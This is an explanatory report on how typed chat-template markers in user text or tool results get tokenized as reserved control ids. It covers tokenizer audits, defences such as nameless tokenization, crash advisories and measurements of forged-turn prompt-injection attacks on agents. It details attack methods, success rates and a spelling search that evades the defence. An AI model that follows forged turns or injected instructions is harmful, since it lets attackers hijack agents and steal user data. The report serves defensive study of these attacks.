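harmony, the library for the gpt-oss format, avoids the combined string. In the example in its guide, OpenAI passes a list of messages to one function and gets token ids back. The source code on Docs.rs has a separate function that looks up the id of each formatting token, so the library doesn't need to find its own markers by searching text. One field still calls for care. OpenAI's example of a tool call puts the text of the constrain marker in the content-type field, so the library presumably converts marker text there. Developers shouldn't copy untrusted text into it.

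Since the second version of its tokenizer, Mistral AI has inserted its markers directly as token ids and encoded the messages separately. Versions 2 and 3 use SentencePiece, which adds a space each time it encodes a piece of text, so every message begins with an extra space. The later Tekken version uses tiktoken and adds no spaces.

This protection comes from Mistral AI's library, and a model loaded with other software can lose it. In *Nameless Tokenization*, Yang, Jang and Lim (2026) tested Ministral-3-8B, a recent Mistral AI model, with standard tokenization and found that typed markers reached the model as reserved ids. They found the same for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Both vendors had published a safer method, but their tokenizer files also work with software that doesn't use it.

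Meta's reference code for Llama 3 encodes message text with tiktoken's special-token check turned off and no special tokens allowed, then adds the markers by id. PyTorch's fine-tuning library, torchtune, uses the same settings, which are meant to encode any special token as regular text, according to a comment in its code.

Hugging Face's tokenizers, which much open-source software uses, convert marker text to reserved ids unless the developer sets split_special_tokens, which security guides usually recommend. llama.cpp leaves the choice to the calling program, but if that program first renders the conversation as one string, it has to let the tokenizer recognise markers, or the template won't work.

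Zhan and colleagues tried six chat and tool markers on vLLM 0.11.0, and all six became reserved ids. Some models don't use the usual template. According to vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, the August 2026 release of that model arranges messages with Python functions instead, and vLLM uses its own built-in version of them. Replacing the template with code helps only if the code keeps messages and markers separate until both are converted to ids. If the code returns a single string, the tokenizer can still convert markers in user text to reserved ids.

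### What the closed services disclose

OpenAI discloses more than Anthropic or Google because the source code of tiktoken and harmony is public. But neither library shows how OpenAI processes a customer's message before it reaches a closed model such as GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI could keep tiktoken's default check, turn it off, or filter the text first.

Anthropic and Google tell developers how to structure messages, but neither appears to have published how its service encodes marker text inside them. Outside experiments, such as those with Gemini's ctrl strings, haven't settled the question.

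Zhan and colleagues studied only models that people run themselves, partly because some hosted APIs reject messages that contain marker text. Customers can see a rejection, but if a service silently deletes a marker or splits it into ordinary tokens, they get a normal reply either way and can't tell which happened.

### Two audits of open-weight tokenizers

In September 2026, two research groups measured how common the problem is. Yang and colleagues started with the 400 most downloaded text-generation models on a public hub. They dropped 120 that had no chat template and 24 whose tokenizers wouldn't load without running code from the model's page, which left 256.

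The researchers ran test conversations through each model's chat template and recorded which control tokens it produced. They then put the text of those tokens into a user message in several ways, such as alone, in a sentence, repeated, or in unusual Unicode forms. A model counted as forgeable if any of these strings produced one of the control tokens' reserved ids. All 256 models were forgeable by default, and all but one were forgeable through the function that serving software uses to render a conversation.

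They repeated every test with split_special_tokens turned on, and 145 models (56.6%) were still forgeable:

| Vendor | Models | Forgeable by default | Forgeable with the option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 59 | 100% | 84.7% |
| Nvidia | 11 | 100% | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek | 18 | 100% | 72.2% |
| IBM | 6 | 100% | 50.0% |
| AllenAI | 4 | 100% | 25.0% |
| Microsoft | 10 | 100% | 20.0% |
| Meta | 8 | 100% | 0% |
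| Google | 5 | 100% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 3 | 100% | 0% |
| Other | 132 | 100% | 50.8% |
| All | 256 | 100% | 56.6% |

The option fails because split_special_tokens affects only the tokens that the tokenizer file flags as "special". Vendors normally flag role markers but often don't flag the markers around tool calls, tool results and reasoning. The tokenizer still converts those unflagged markers to single ids, and the model has learned their function. In Qwen3.8-27B, for example, six of the eight control tokens that the template produces lack the flag.

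Vendors probably leave the flag off to keep tool-call markers in the output text. Software that turns a model's reply back into text commonly drops special tokens so that users don't see them, but a program that looks for tool calls in that text needs the markers around them. As a side effect, the option no longer covers those markers in the input.

Meta's score is zero partly because Llama 3.1's tokenizer declares no tool markers of this kind, so there are none for the option to miss. Google's result is more informative because Gemma 4 does have tool markers. Gemma-4-31B's template produces 13 control tokens, all with the flag, so the option can fully cover a detailed tool format.

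Zhan and colleagues asked only whether the option misses tool or reasoning markers. They took the hub's 400 most-downloaded chat models that had a template and loaded without custom code. Many of these models share a tokenizer, so they grouped the ones that behaved identically and got 67 distinct configurations. They counted a marker only if an attacker could make its id appear where the template would not have put it.

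The option missed at least one such marker in 33 of the 67 configurations. Those 33 cover 255 of the 400 models, or 64%, because some of the affected configurations are especially popular. The number of missed markers ranged from 1 to 19, with a median of 4:

| Model | Added tokens the option misses | Of these, tool or reasoning markers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18 | 13 |
| GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.6 | 14 | 10 |
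| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 7 | 7 |
| Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | 12 | 6 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 6 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1, Llama 3.3, gpt-oss | 0 | 0 |

The audits reported different percentages, 56.6% and 64%, because they covered different sets of models and counted different things, but they found the same cause. The missed markers matter more for AI agents than for simple chatbots because they show where a tool result ends, and agents read web pages and emails as tool results. In the second audit, the option also missed a role marker in four models.

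Both audits describe what the tokenizer files allow, so an operator who encodes messages separately can be safe with any of these models. Few operators seem to use even the incomplete option. In their conference slides, Ding and colleagues estimate that about 0% of open-source models have it turned on, and say that serving frameworks fail to start when it is. A framework that encodes the whole conversation at once can't use the option, because it would split the template's markers along with the forged ones.

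### Deleting, masking and escaping

Another repair is to change the message before it reaches the tokenizer. Yang and colleagues compared three ways of doing this: deleting any control token's text, replacing it with a neutral placeholder, and "escaping" it by swapping its characters for full-width Unicode look-alikes.

All three filters work as long as the list of markers is complete. The researchers generated 16,415 altered copies of real markers by changing the case, inserting spaces or invisible characters, and applying Unicode conversions. Without any defence, 27.3% of the copies still produced a reserved id, presumably because some of the changes left the original marker intact. With split_special_tokens, the share fell to 5.1%, though it was 18.3% on Qwen3.8-27B. The three filters stopped every copy.

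However, filters damage the text. A developer who pastes a server log into a chat and asks why the template is broken needs the markers to reach the model. If a filter deletes them, the model answers from an altered log. Deletion also can't be undone, because the filtered message doesn't show whether the original contained a marker.

A developer can also easily write a repair that seems to work but doesn't, and Zhan and colleagues describe two examples. The developer may turn on split_special_tokens, test it with a role marker and conclude that the problem is solved, because the option gives no warning about the markers it misses. Or the developer may bypass the table by calling the byte-pair encoder directly. This handles the markers correctly but skips the steps that prepare ordinary text, so it drops emoji, spaces at the start of a text and some accents. Since markers consist of plain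 ASCII characters, a test on markers alone would not reveal the damage.

### Nameless tokenization

Yang and colleagues propose leaving messages unchanged and stopping the encoder from converting a marker's text to its id. They call a control token "nameless" if it has an id and an embedding vector but no text that the encoder converts to that id. The model needs no retraining because it receives the same ids from the template as before.

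The method has four steps:

1. Make a copy of the tokenizer, empty its table of added tokens, and remove the step that automatically inserts document markers. This copy is the content encoder.
2. Run the chat template with a placeholder in place of each message.
3. Cut the result wherever the template wrote a control token, and write that token's reserved id directly.
4. Put the messages back in place of the placeholders, and use the content encoder for everything between one control token and the next.

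In the Qwen3 example, step 3 converts each of the template's two start-of-turn markers to token ID 151644. A placeholder still stands in for the user's text at that point, so the content encoder converts the user's copy of the marker to six ordinary tokens at step 4.

To state the goal precisely, let $C$ be the set of reserved ids that the template uses, and let $E(t)$ be the ids that the encoder produces from a text $t$. An attacker can't forge a control token if

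$$E(t) \cap C = \varnothing$$

for every text $t$ that the attacker could write. In words, no text may produce an id from $C$. A standard tokenizer breaks this condition with the simplest possible text, the marker itself. The content encoder satisfies it for every text, because the only part of the tokenizer that could produce those ids is now empty. Nobody has to guess which disguises an attacker might try, as the designer of a filter does.

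Step 4 avoids the kind of trace that Mistral AI's earlier versions left. Encoding a message separately from the surrounding text can change the token ids where the two meet, so the content encoder receives the role name, line break and message as one piece, as a standard tokenizer would. For all 296 ordinary test prompts, the ids matched those from standard tokenization. Average accuracy was 88.9%, compared with 89.1% for standard tokenization, and the difference came from random variation in one model.

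Zhan and colleagues built a similar encoder that encodes the trusted and untrusted parts of a prompt separately. It adds at most one token to an ordinary prompt. In tests, it changed no tokens in 545 normal tool outputs from one agent benchmark and 17 from another.

The guarantee of nameless tokenization has an exception. In Kimi-K2, a model from Moonshot AI, the ids of five tool markers lie inside the base vocabulary, so byte-pair encoding could produce them even with an empty table. The proposed solution for such cases considers every way to divide a text into vocabulary entries, excludes those that use a reserved id, and picks the one with the fewest tokens. A valid division always exists because every byte has its own token. Developers using nameless tokenization should therefore first check whether a model's reserved ids lie inside its base vocabulary.

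#### How well models can still read the markers

To measure how much each repair reduces accuracy on text that contains control markers, Yang and colleagues wrote 200 questions. Each question included a short block resembling a log entry or a transcript, with two of the model's own markers in it. The model had to copy the block exactly, give the first marker, count the markers, or replace each one with "REDACTED". The scores are percentages of correct answers, averaged over five models from different vendors.

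| Treatment of the message | Copy | First | Count | Redact | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8 | 20.0 | 6.4 | 0.8 | 8.5 |
| Delete | 0.0 | 8.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| Mask | 0.0 | 9.2 | 32.8 | 50.0 | 23.0 |
| Escape | 0.0 | 9.2 | 39.6 | 47.6 | 24.1 |
| Nameless | 74.0 | 81.2 | 42.8 | 41.6 | 59.9 |

The low score without any defence is perhaps the most surprising result, because nothing has been removed from the message. Yang and colleagues explain that a model copying a control-token marker tends to produce the reserved id, which can end its turn. The default encoding is therefore unsafe and also works badly for honest users.

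Nameless tokenization has a large advantage when the answer has to contain the marker's exact text. It is only slightly better than escaping for counting, and masking is better for redaction, probably because a uniform placeholder is easy to find and replace. The questions are artificial and don't show how often people send text with control markers, which is probably rare in most chats but common among programmers who build chat software.

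The guarantee covers only the conversion from text to ids. A program that lets outsiders submit ids directly is still vulnerable, and so is a model that follows an instruction in plain English or reacts to text that looks like a marker. The effect of changing the encoding on attack success varies widely between models. But the change has almost no drawbacks and lets users discuss markers normally, so there is little reason to keep the current default for message text.

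### Crashes from placeholder tokens

A marker that becomes a reserved id can also cause errors in the serving software itself, before the model produces anything. At Black Hat Europe 2025, a security conference, Ding and colleagues showed that short text messages could crash several widely used inference engines, including vLLM and Ollama.

The crashes involved image and video placeholders. When a user uploads a picture, the software normally inserts the placeholders and stores the picture's dimensions in a list. An attacker instead types the placeholder's text without uploading anything. The tokenizer converts that text to a reserved id, so the engine looks for a picture that doesn't exist.

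GitHub's *GHSA-HPV8-X276-M59F* (2026), a security advisory that credits Ding and Xu, describes a failure in vLLM. To work out the position of each token, vLLM counted the placeholders in the message and looked up the dimensions of each picture or video. The list of dimensions was empty, and the code read the first entry without checking the list's length. The error could shut down the worker process, and in some deployments someone had to restart it by hand. A single request could cause the shutdown, and since one server may handle hundreds of users, other customers could lose service too.

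Other engines failed differently. In Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM, the first request left the engine in an inconsistent state and the second crashed the process running on the graphics processor. Ollama, running Google's Gemma 3, tried to read memory outside the permitted area. Both engines must therefore also have converted typed placeholders to reserved ids, at least in the versions the researchers tested.

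The researchers reported the problem in July and August 2025. Google, Nvidia and Microsoft fixed their cloud platforms. Meta considered it "self-DoS", meaning that attackers could interrupt only their own sessions. The developers of MLX, a framework for Apple hardware, said the problem wasn't a vulnerability. The developers of SGLang, TensorRT-LLM, Ollama and Hugging Face's inference engine had not responded by the time of the talk.

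The slides list vLLM as fixed, but OSV's *CVE-2026-44222* (2026), an entry published in a public vulnerability database in May 2026, lists every version from 0.6.1 up to 0.20.0 as affected. The slides may refer to a partial fix or one that hadn't yet been released, but in any case operators should go by the version number. The flaw can make a service unavailable, and its severity rating of 6.5 out of 10 assumes that it doesn't expose or alter data.

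Ding and colleagues also tested whether control tokens could reveal or change other users' conversations. They used a fuzzer, a program that sends large numbers of unusual inputs, and found no case of either. Because they tested from the outside, without access to the servers' internal state, this is only weak evidence that no such flaw exists.

The affected platforms included Google Vertex AI and Microsoft Azure, but the crashes don't show how Gemini or OpenAI's models encode user text. Both platforms also host open-weight models, and the crashes may have occurred in the engines that serve those.

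A missing length check is an ordinary programming mistake, and adding the check stops the crash. But typed placeholders still become reserved ids, so other code that relies on those ids could fail in a new way. Encoding user text separately would prevent all of these errors, because a placeholder's id could then come only from the software that handled a real upload.

### Unrelated replies from DeepSeek

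In May 2026, users of DeepSeek's website found that typing the think tag, the marker that opens a block of reasoning, could make the model answer a question they had never asked. 經濟通通訊社's *【ＡＩ】DeepSeek回應個別字符觸發異常回覆* (2026), a Hong Kong news agency's report, says this happened in the site's fast mode. When users told the model to repeat their question, it gave a different one that seemed to come from someone else.

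Many people suspected a leak. The article *Пользователи DeepSeek рассказали о баге, из-за которого чат-бот присылает фрагменты из переписок*, on the Russian technology site vc.ru, reports that some of DeepSeek's replies contained personal details. It also mentions earlier cases of people seeing strangers' chats, including a 2023 fault that led OpenAI to take ChatGPT offline temporarily.

DeepSeek responded on 19 May that its engineers had investigated thoroughly and that special strings such as the think tag had occasionally caused the model to hallucinate. The company said there was no security problem and no leak of private data.

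There is little independent evidence either way. Before DeepSeek's statement, an editor at vc.ru tried and failed to reproduce the bug. DeepSeek may already have changed something by then, or the bug may not have appeared during the test, since the company described it as occasional. Nobody outside DeepSeek could compare the strange replies with its stored conversations.

#### The empty audio query

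An OpenAI case shows that a model can produce convincing but unrelated text without any leak. In May 2025, a security researcher was using gpt-4o-transcribe, a speech-to-text model, on recordings close to the 1,500-second limit. Instead of a transcript or an error message, the service sometimes returned text on other subjects and in other languages. In a blog post, requilence (2025) warned that the service was exposing other users' conversations.

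The researcher concluded that one reply must have leaked from a real session in which someone had used web search. The evidence seemed strong because the reply was a detailed financial report on an obscure company in Kazakhstan, with Cyrillic headings and calculated ratios. When the researcher asked ChatGPT for the same report without web access, it said that it didn't have the figures.

OpenAI replied in July that the cause was a tokenization bug. When a recording exceeded certain limits, the software cut it down to nothing and sent the model an empty query. A language model still generates text when its input is empty. With no question to narrow the choice, the first token can begin a text on almost any subject, but each later token has to fit the ones before it. If the first few words are the heading of a financial report, the most probable continuation is the rest of the report.

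The researcher rechecked the Kazakh report and found that most of the figures were suspiciously round, such as 17,000,000 and 25,000,000, and didn't match public filings. The post now includes a correction and an apology. ChatGPT had earlier said that it lacked the figures, which was true and also consistent with the report being made up.

Something similar could explain the DeepSeek replies. According to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, the think tag normally comes after a question, at the start of the model's reasoning. A message with only the tag contains no question, so a model that has learned to reason after the tag may invent a question and answer it. If asked to repeat the user's question, it could only repeat the one it had invented. The replies would look like somebody else's conversation because the model learned from conversations.

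This makes DeepSeek's account plausible but doesn't confirm it. Fluent text, a consistent topic and even a person's name are weak evidence of a leak, since a model can produce all of them from an empty prompt. Much stronger evidence would be a user recognising an exact message they had recently sent, but neither news report mentions such a case. Even if the replies were hallucinations and no conversation leaked, a name or address in them could be real, because models sometimes repeat passages from their training data.

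DeepSeek said it would train the model to recognise special strings and handle them better. Training may help, but the result would still depend on how the model responds each time. If the typed tag was reaching the model as a reserved id, DeepSeek could also have changed how user messages are encoded. The usual option might not have been enough, since it misses 13 tool and reasoning markers in the older DeepSeek-V3.1. A content encoder without the table of reserved ids would have delivered the tag as ordinary characters.

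## How much of a forged marker's force comes from the token itself

A forged marker could influence a model in two ways. It may reach the model as a reserved id, whose embedding the model has learned to associate with real turn boundaries. It may also work because its text resembles a boundary, which a model can recognise even from ordinary tokens. Encoding user text separately removes the reserved id but leaves the text unchanged, so it defends only against the first.

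Forged markers help attackers. *ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) measured the effect on six open-weight models with two benchmarks for AI agents. In AgentDojo, an agent works through multi-step tasks such as banking and travel booking, and an attack succeeds only if the agent carries out the attacker's goal. In InjecAgent, the agent reads one poisoned tool result, and an attack succeeds if the agent then calls the attacker's tool. On AgentDojo, a plain malicious instruction succeeded 5.18% of the time on average, and one wrapped in the target model's own chat template succeeded 32.05% of the time. On InjecAgent, the wrapping raised the average success rate to 45.90%, compared with 15.13% for the plain instruction. The effect varied a lot. The success rate against gpt-oss-120b rose from 0.3% to 51.4% on AgentDojo, while the rate against Grok-2, whose template has few markers, hardly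 changed on InjecAgent.

Two follow-up tests by Chang and colleagues only partly separate the effect of a marker's token id from that of its appearance. When they rewrote the markers in look-alike Unicode characters, attack success on a large Qwen3 model fell from 54.8% to 17.5%, the same rate as for plain text. The rewriting changed both the characters and the ids, so the drop could be due to either. They also attacked the same model with the markers of gpt-oss, which have no reserved ids in Qwen's tokenizer. These succeeded in 36.0% of AgentDojo cases, about twice the plain-text rate, so appearance must have some effect, although the same markers did worse than plain text on InjecAgent. Kimi-K2's template reached 47.0% on AgentDojo, but it shares the im_end marker with Qwen's and may have included a real reserved id. The models ran behind a hosted API, so nobody could check which ids they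 received.

### Same characters, different ids

Zhan and colleagues ran the models themselves and supplied token ids directly, which let them change the ids without changing a single character. They placed a forged block in a tool result. The block closes the tool's turn, opens a system turn containing the attacker's instruction, and then opens a new user turn. They tested four versions:

| Version | Forged markers | Rest of the tool result |
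|---|---|---|
| Reserved | reserved ids | normal encoding |
| Split | ordinary tokens | normal encoding |
| Matched | reserved ids | some ordinary words cut into extra tokens |
| Plaintext | none, only role labels in plain words | normal encoding |

Comparing Reserved with Split wouldn't be quite fair. Splitting the markers removes their ids, but it also adds between 7 and 33 tokens, and an unusual token sequence can change a model's behaviour by itself. The Matched version controls for this. It keeps the markers' ids and cuts ordinary words at the start of the tool result into odd pieces until the prompt has exactly as many tokens as in Split. The effect of the reserved ids is then

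$$\Delta = \text{ASR}(\text{Matched}) - \text{ASR}(\text{Split})$$

where ASR is the attack success rate. For GLM-4.5, for example, 71.1% minus 11.1% gives a gap of 60.0 points. If cutting up the words does any harm to the attack, it lowers the Matched rate and makes the gap look smaller than it is.

The main experiment used 400 "direct harm" cases from InjecAgent, in which the attacker wants a harmful tool call, and 400 "data stealing" cases, in which the attacker wants the user's data. Zhan and colleagues ran every comparison three to five times and accepted a gap only if it was statistically significant in every run. The table gives success rates in percent and gaps in percentage points, with small mismatches due to rounding.

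| Model | Attack | Plaintext | Reserved | Matched | Split | Gap Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | direct harm | 51.6 | 98.2 | 97.8 | 39.7 | 58.2 |
| | data stealing | 53.4 | 99.5 | 99.2 | 49.1 | 50.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | direct harm | 0.0 | 71.5 | 71.1 | 11.1 | 60.0 |
| | data stealing | 8.0 | 92.3 | 92.7 | 27.2 | 65.5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | direct harm | 31.1 | 85.0 | 84.8 | 26.2 | 58.6 |
| | data stealing | 57.8 | 76.9 | 78.6 | 39.3 | 39.3 |
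| Qwen3-8B | direct harm | 20.4 | 84.8 | 83.4 | 75.3 | 8.1 |
| | data stealing | 41.6 | 90.9 | 90.0 | 89.5 | 0.5 |

On three of the four model families, the reserved ids account for most of the attack's success. The extra tokens hardly matter, since Matched is always within 1.7 points of Reserved. Putting them right beside the marker noticeably narrowed the gap only on Llama-3.1, and even there it stayed above 40 points. On Llama-3.1 and Seed-OSS-36B, a marker without its id did worse than plain role labels, so an attacker who knew about the defence would do better to leave the marker out.

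Qwen3-8B is the exception, as the split marker still worked in 75.3% of direct-harm cases, compared with 20.4% for plain text. The model seems sensitive to the marker's exact spelling. Capitalising the first letter, which keeps the length and token count the same, lowered the attack's success rate by 39 points. On the other models, including the larger Qwen3-32B, the same change shifted the rate by less than 10 points in either direction.

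On Qwen3-8B, the reserved id mattered much more when Zhan and colleagues turned reasoning off. The gap on direct harm between attacks with reserved ids and the split version grew from 8.1 to 49.8 points, mostly because the split version's success rate fell from 75.3% to 35.8%. Attacks with reserved ids became slightly more successful. The model acts on the forged turn straight away when the id is present, but otherwise it apparently has to work out from the text that a new turn has begun, and it often needs reasoning to do that. On Qwen3-32B, turning reasoning off similarly widened the gap from 17.6 to 34.7 points.

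The gaps were smaller on AgentDojo, at 10.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 6.8 for Qwen3-32B over 409 task-attack pairs. Full agent tasks are harder to hijack, and a lower success rate limits how large the gap can be. In the banking tasks, attacks on Llama-3.1 succeeded 22.5% of the time with reserved ids and 6.7% with split markers. Splitting the markers therefore lowered the success rate by only about 16 points, but this was a relative reduction of about 70%.

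### The vector behind the id

A reserved id does nothing in the model except select an embedding vector. Zhan and colleagues therefore kept every token in place and replaced only the vector at each forged marker, using all 510 direct-harm cases:

| Vector at the marker's position | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| the marker's own | 98.2 | 84.1 |
| another control token's | 96.1 | 86.9 |
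| the nearest ordinary token's | 98.4 | 78.2 |
| the average of the marker's ordinary tokens | 58.4 | 76.9 |
| for comparison, Split | 39.8 | 78.2 |

Replacing the marker's vector with that of a different control token barely weakened the attack. The substitutes were Qwen's end-of-document marker and a Llama marker for tool calls, neither of which normally opens a message. This suggests that the vector signals something less specific than a new turn with instructions, perhaps that the surrounding text has ended and template text has begun.

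On Llama-3.1, replacing the marker's vector with that of the nearest ordinary token worked just as well. On Qwen3-8B, the same swap did no better than splitting the marker. This may be because no ordinary token in that model is close to the start-of-turn marker; none has a cosine similarity above 0.070 with it, where 1 means the same direction.

An attacker can type ordinary tokens but can't send vectors. To test whether ordinary tokens can defeat separate encoding, Zhan and colleagues searched 115 to 133 replacement spellings for each model, none of which produced a reserved id. They chose the best spelling on one set of cases and tested it on another. For comparison, they also tried six simple respellings chosen in advance. The rates are for direct harm.

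| Model | No defence | Defence, six simple respellings | Defence, best spelling found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.0 | 52.8 | 92.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 72.0 | 26.3 | 70.4 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8 | 33.0 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.7 | 74.9 | 81.2 |

On the first three models, the best spelling replaced each marker with an ordinary token near it in embedding space. Such a token need not resemble a marker, and a filter that searches for markers would miss it. Separate encoding therefore offers strong protection against someone who copies the published template, but removes only 1.6 to 12.2 points against someone who can search for such substitutes. The search requires the model's embedding table and many trial runs, so it should be harder against a closed model.

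The preference for reserved markers seems to come mostly from chat training. Base models don't end their turns, so Zhan and colleagues couldn't count their tool calls. Instead, they started a tool call for the model and compared its logits, the raw scores a model gives to possible next tokens, for the attacker's tool and the user's tool. In three pairs of models, they measured how much the reserved ids shifted this comparison towards the attacker:

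| Model | Base | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | +0.15 | +7.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.46 | +0.68 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | −2.60 | +0.33 |

A shift of 0.68 roughly doubles the odds of the attacker's tool, and a shift of 7.82 multiplies them by about 2,500. All three tuned models clearly favoured the reserved marker, by very different amounts, while none of the base models did. Nobody has explained why the smallest model has by far the largest shift.

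### Forged turns in a user's message

Yang and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion when they tested their nameless tokenization, which encodes message text without reserved ids. Their models did simple text tasks, such as judging whether a review was positive. The attack placed an instruction at the end of the data telling the model to reply with a particular string, and it succeeded if the string appeared in the answer. The forged version closed the user's turn, added a short assistant reply and opened a new user turn for the instruction.

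The instruction stayed the same throughout, and only the marker text before it or its encoding changed. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Model | No marker | Added by appearance | Marker as ordinary tokens | Added by the id | Marker as reserved ids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 57.8 | 41.2 | 99.0 | 0.7 | 99.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.2 | 36.5 | 99.7 | 0.3 | 100.0 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 3.0 | 64.2 | 67.2 | 32.8 | 100.0 |
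| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.9 | 8.1 | 98.0 | 2.0 | 100.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 98.0 | 2.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Average | 62.4 | 30.4 | 92.8 | 7.1 | 99.9 |

Text that looks like a marker raises the average success rate by 30.4 points, from 62.4% to 92.8%, and using the reserved id adds another 7.1 points, bringing it to 99.9%. A misspelled marker with no reserved id reached 93.0%, so the exact spelling made little difference.

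Appearance had already brought the rate to 92.8%, so the id could add at most 7.2 points. It added 7.1, and this small gain therefore doesn't show that the id is weak. Most of the gain came from Ministral, the one model on which the attack with ordinary tokens still failed fairly often. On Llama-3.1, the id could have added at most 0.3 points, however strong its effect.

A second injected instruction, disguised as a request for a verification code, complicates this explanation. Its average success rate was 85.0% with no marker, 92.0% with the marker as ordinary text and 90.8% with reserved ids. On Ministral, where the reserved id had added 32.8 points with the first instruction, it lowered the success rate of the second by 1.4 points, although that rate had plenty of room to rise. Yang and colleagues don't explain why the wording of the instruction mattered so much.

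### Adding one defensive sentence

The id becomes much more important if the prompt contains some defence of its own. Yang and colleagues added one sentence to the system message, telling the model to treat the user's message as data and ignore any instructions in it:

| Model | No marker | Marker as ordinary tokens | Marker as reserved ids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.0 | 2.4 | 8.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.1 | 50.0 | 98.3 |
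| Ministral-3-8B | 0.0 | 23.3 | 99.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 65.2 | 41.2 | 45.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.0 | 100.0 | 98.3 |

On Llama-3.1 and Ministral, the sentence stops nearly all plain injections but almost no forged turns with reserved ids. The model probably applies the rule to the user's message and treats the forged boundary as the end of that message. Without the reserved ids, the success rate of forged turns falls by 48.3 points on Llama-3.1 and 75.7 on Ministral. Averaged over all five models, reserved ids add about 26.5 points to the success rate when the sentence is present, compared with 7.1 when it is absent.

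The instruction worked by itself on Gemma and failed on gpt-oss-20b, so the encoding of the forged markers made little difference on either model. On Qwen3.8-27B, a plain instruction worked more often than a forged turn in either encoding. Perhaps the model treated the markers as a sign of an attack, but the experiment doesn't test that.

An operator should therefore use both measures, because separate encoding prevents few attacks on a prompt that has no other defence, and a defensive sentence may fail completely against real reserved ids. Together they still let through half of the forged turns on Llama-3.1.

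### Forged tool results and system messages

For a forged tool result, the reserved token id appears to matter more than anything else. Without the defensive sentence, the average success rate was 33.1% with reserved ids and 7.4% without them. Only two of the five models have a tool role in their template, and the attack never worked on one of them, Ministral, with reserved ids. The average therefore reflects a single model, Qwen3.8-27B, where removing the reserved ids lowered the success rate from 66.2% to 14.5%. With the defensive sentence, the rate fell from 53.4% to 0.7%.

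Yang and colleagues suggest that a model has no reason to treat text as a tool result unless reserved ids mark it as one. That explains the drop, but not why the forged result was a poor attack to begin with, when a plain instruction in the same place succeeded 89.9% of the time on Qwen3.8-27B. The model may have learned to treat tool results as information rather than instructions, in which case disguising an instruction as a tool result would weaken the attack.

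Zhan and colleagues also tested forged blocks made only of tool markers, which the usual tokenizer option often misses. The reserved ids added 9.4 to 19.9 points on the four models with such markers, and the attack was much weaker than a forged system turn on all four. The two groups agree that ids matter for tool markers but disagree on how much.

Removing the reserved ids raised the average success rate of forged system turns from 46.9% to 68.0%. The rate rose from 25.7% to 90.9% on Llama-3.1, from 8.8% to 51.7% on Gemma and from zero to 27.0% on Ministral, but fell from 100% to 71.3% on Qwen3.8-27B.

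Yang and colleagues' explanation is that ordinary tokens leave the forged text inside the turn the model is about to answer. The instruction is then part of the user's message, and these models usually do what the user asks. A forged block with reserved ids instead ends the user's message, puts the instruction in a separate system turn and opens another user turn. The model may answer that last turn, which contains little or nothing, and ignore the instruction before it. On Llama-3.1, an instruction with no markers at all succeeded 63.5% of the time, so the real system marker was making the attack less effective.

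### Two studies that found little role for the id

In *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection*, Deng, Wu and colleagues (2026) split the markers in a forged template into single characters. The probability that Qwen3-8B would make the attacker's tool call barely changed, from 100.00% to 99.99%. Replacing the angle brackets with their HTML codes reduced it to 46.29%, and removing the brackets reduced it to 0.05%. They concluded that the attack depends on tag-like syntax rather than particular tokens.

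Zhan and colleagues think the measurement could not have shown an effect. Deng and colleagues had selected cases in which their attack worked and a plain injection failed, and the probability was already at its maximum. When Zhan and colleagues measured their own cases in a similar way, the probability on Qwen3-8B fell by only 0.14 points, although the same split reduced the attack success rate by 54 points. On Llama-3.1, where the probability started lower, it fell from 95.5% to 55.7%.

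The measured probability can stay near 100% while attacks fail because the repeated measurement started a tool call for the model and recorded only which tool it would name. In a normal run, the model may not call any tool, and the measurement can't detect this. With markers split in the usual way, about 25% of Qwen3-8B's replies contained no tool call and about 75% of the attacks succeeded, so nearly all the failures were replies without a tool call.

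It's less certain that the original experiment had the same blind spot. Deng and colleagues describe their figure as the probability of the token that opens a tool call, which should fall if the model decides not to call a tool. Their forged template was also different. They found that the model's attention to the attack text fell from 10.82 to 6.22 after the split, so the encoding had some effect inside the model even though the final probability barely changed.

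In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) make the broader claim that models identify the speaker mainly by how the text sounds. They tested this with probes like those that detect backdoors, trained on the same neutral web text placed inside each role's markers in turn, so that only the markers differed. For each token, a probe estimates how strongly the model represents it as coming from the user, a tool or another role.

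The next test put real users' messages inside genuine tool markers. The probes still rated the messages as 76% to 88% user text on four models, and never more than 20% tool text, so the markers did not determine the role. In another test, on gpt-oss-20b, the probes rated untagged text at the start of the sequence as almost entirely system text, but rated a properly marked system message that began at token 100 as only about 5% system text.

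The probe readings also predicted behaviour. Ye and colleagues placed the same command in web pages, surrounded it with 212 different kinds of text, and ran 1,000 attacks on gpt-oss-20b. Some versions used chat markers from other models, and others stated in plain English that the text came from the user. The attack succeeded 2% of the time when the command registered least strongly as user text and 70% when it registered most strongly. The link between probe readings and attack success remained after they accounted for the role each version claimed.

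This is good evidence that appearance matters, but Ye and colleagues never compared a reserved marker with the same marker split into ordinary tokens. They showed that a real tool marker often fails to make user-like text register as tool output. That doesn't rule out a large effect from a forged boundary. Gaps of 39 to 66 points with identical text would be hard to explain if markers had no effect. Style seems to affect how a model interprets text within a turn, while a reserved id can also cause the model to treat what follows as a new turn.

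### Which differences explain the disagreement

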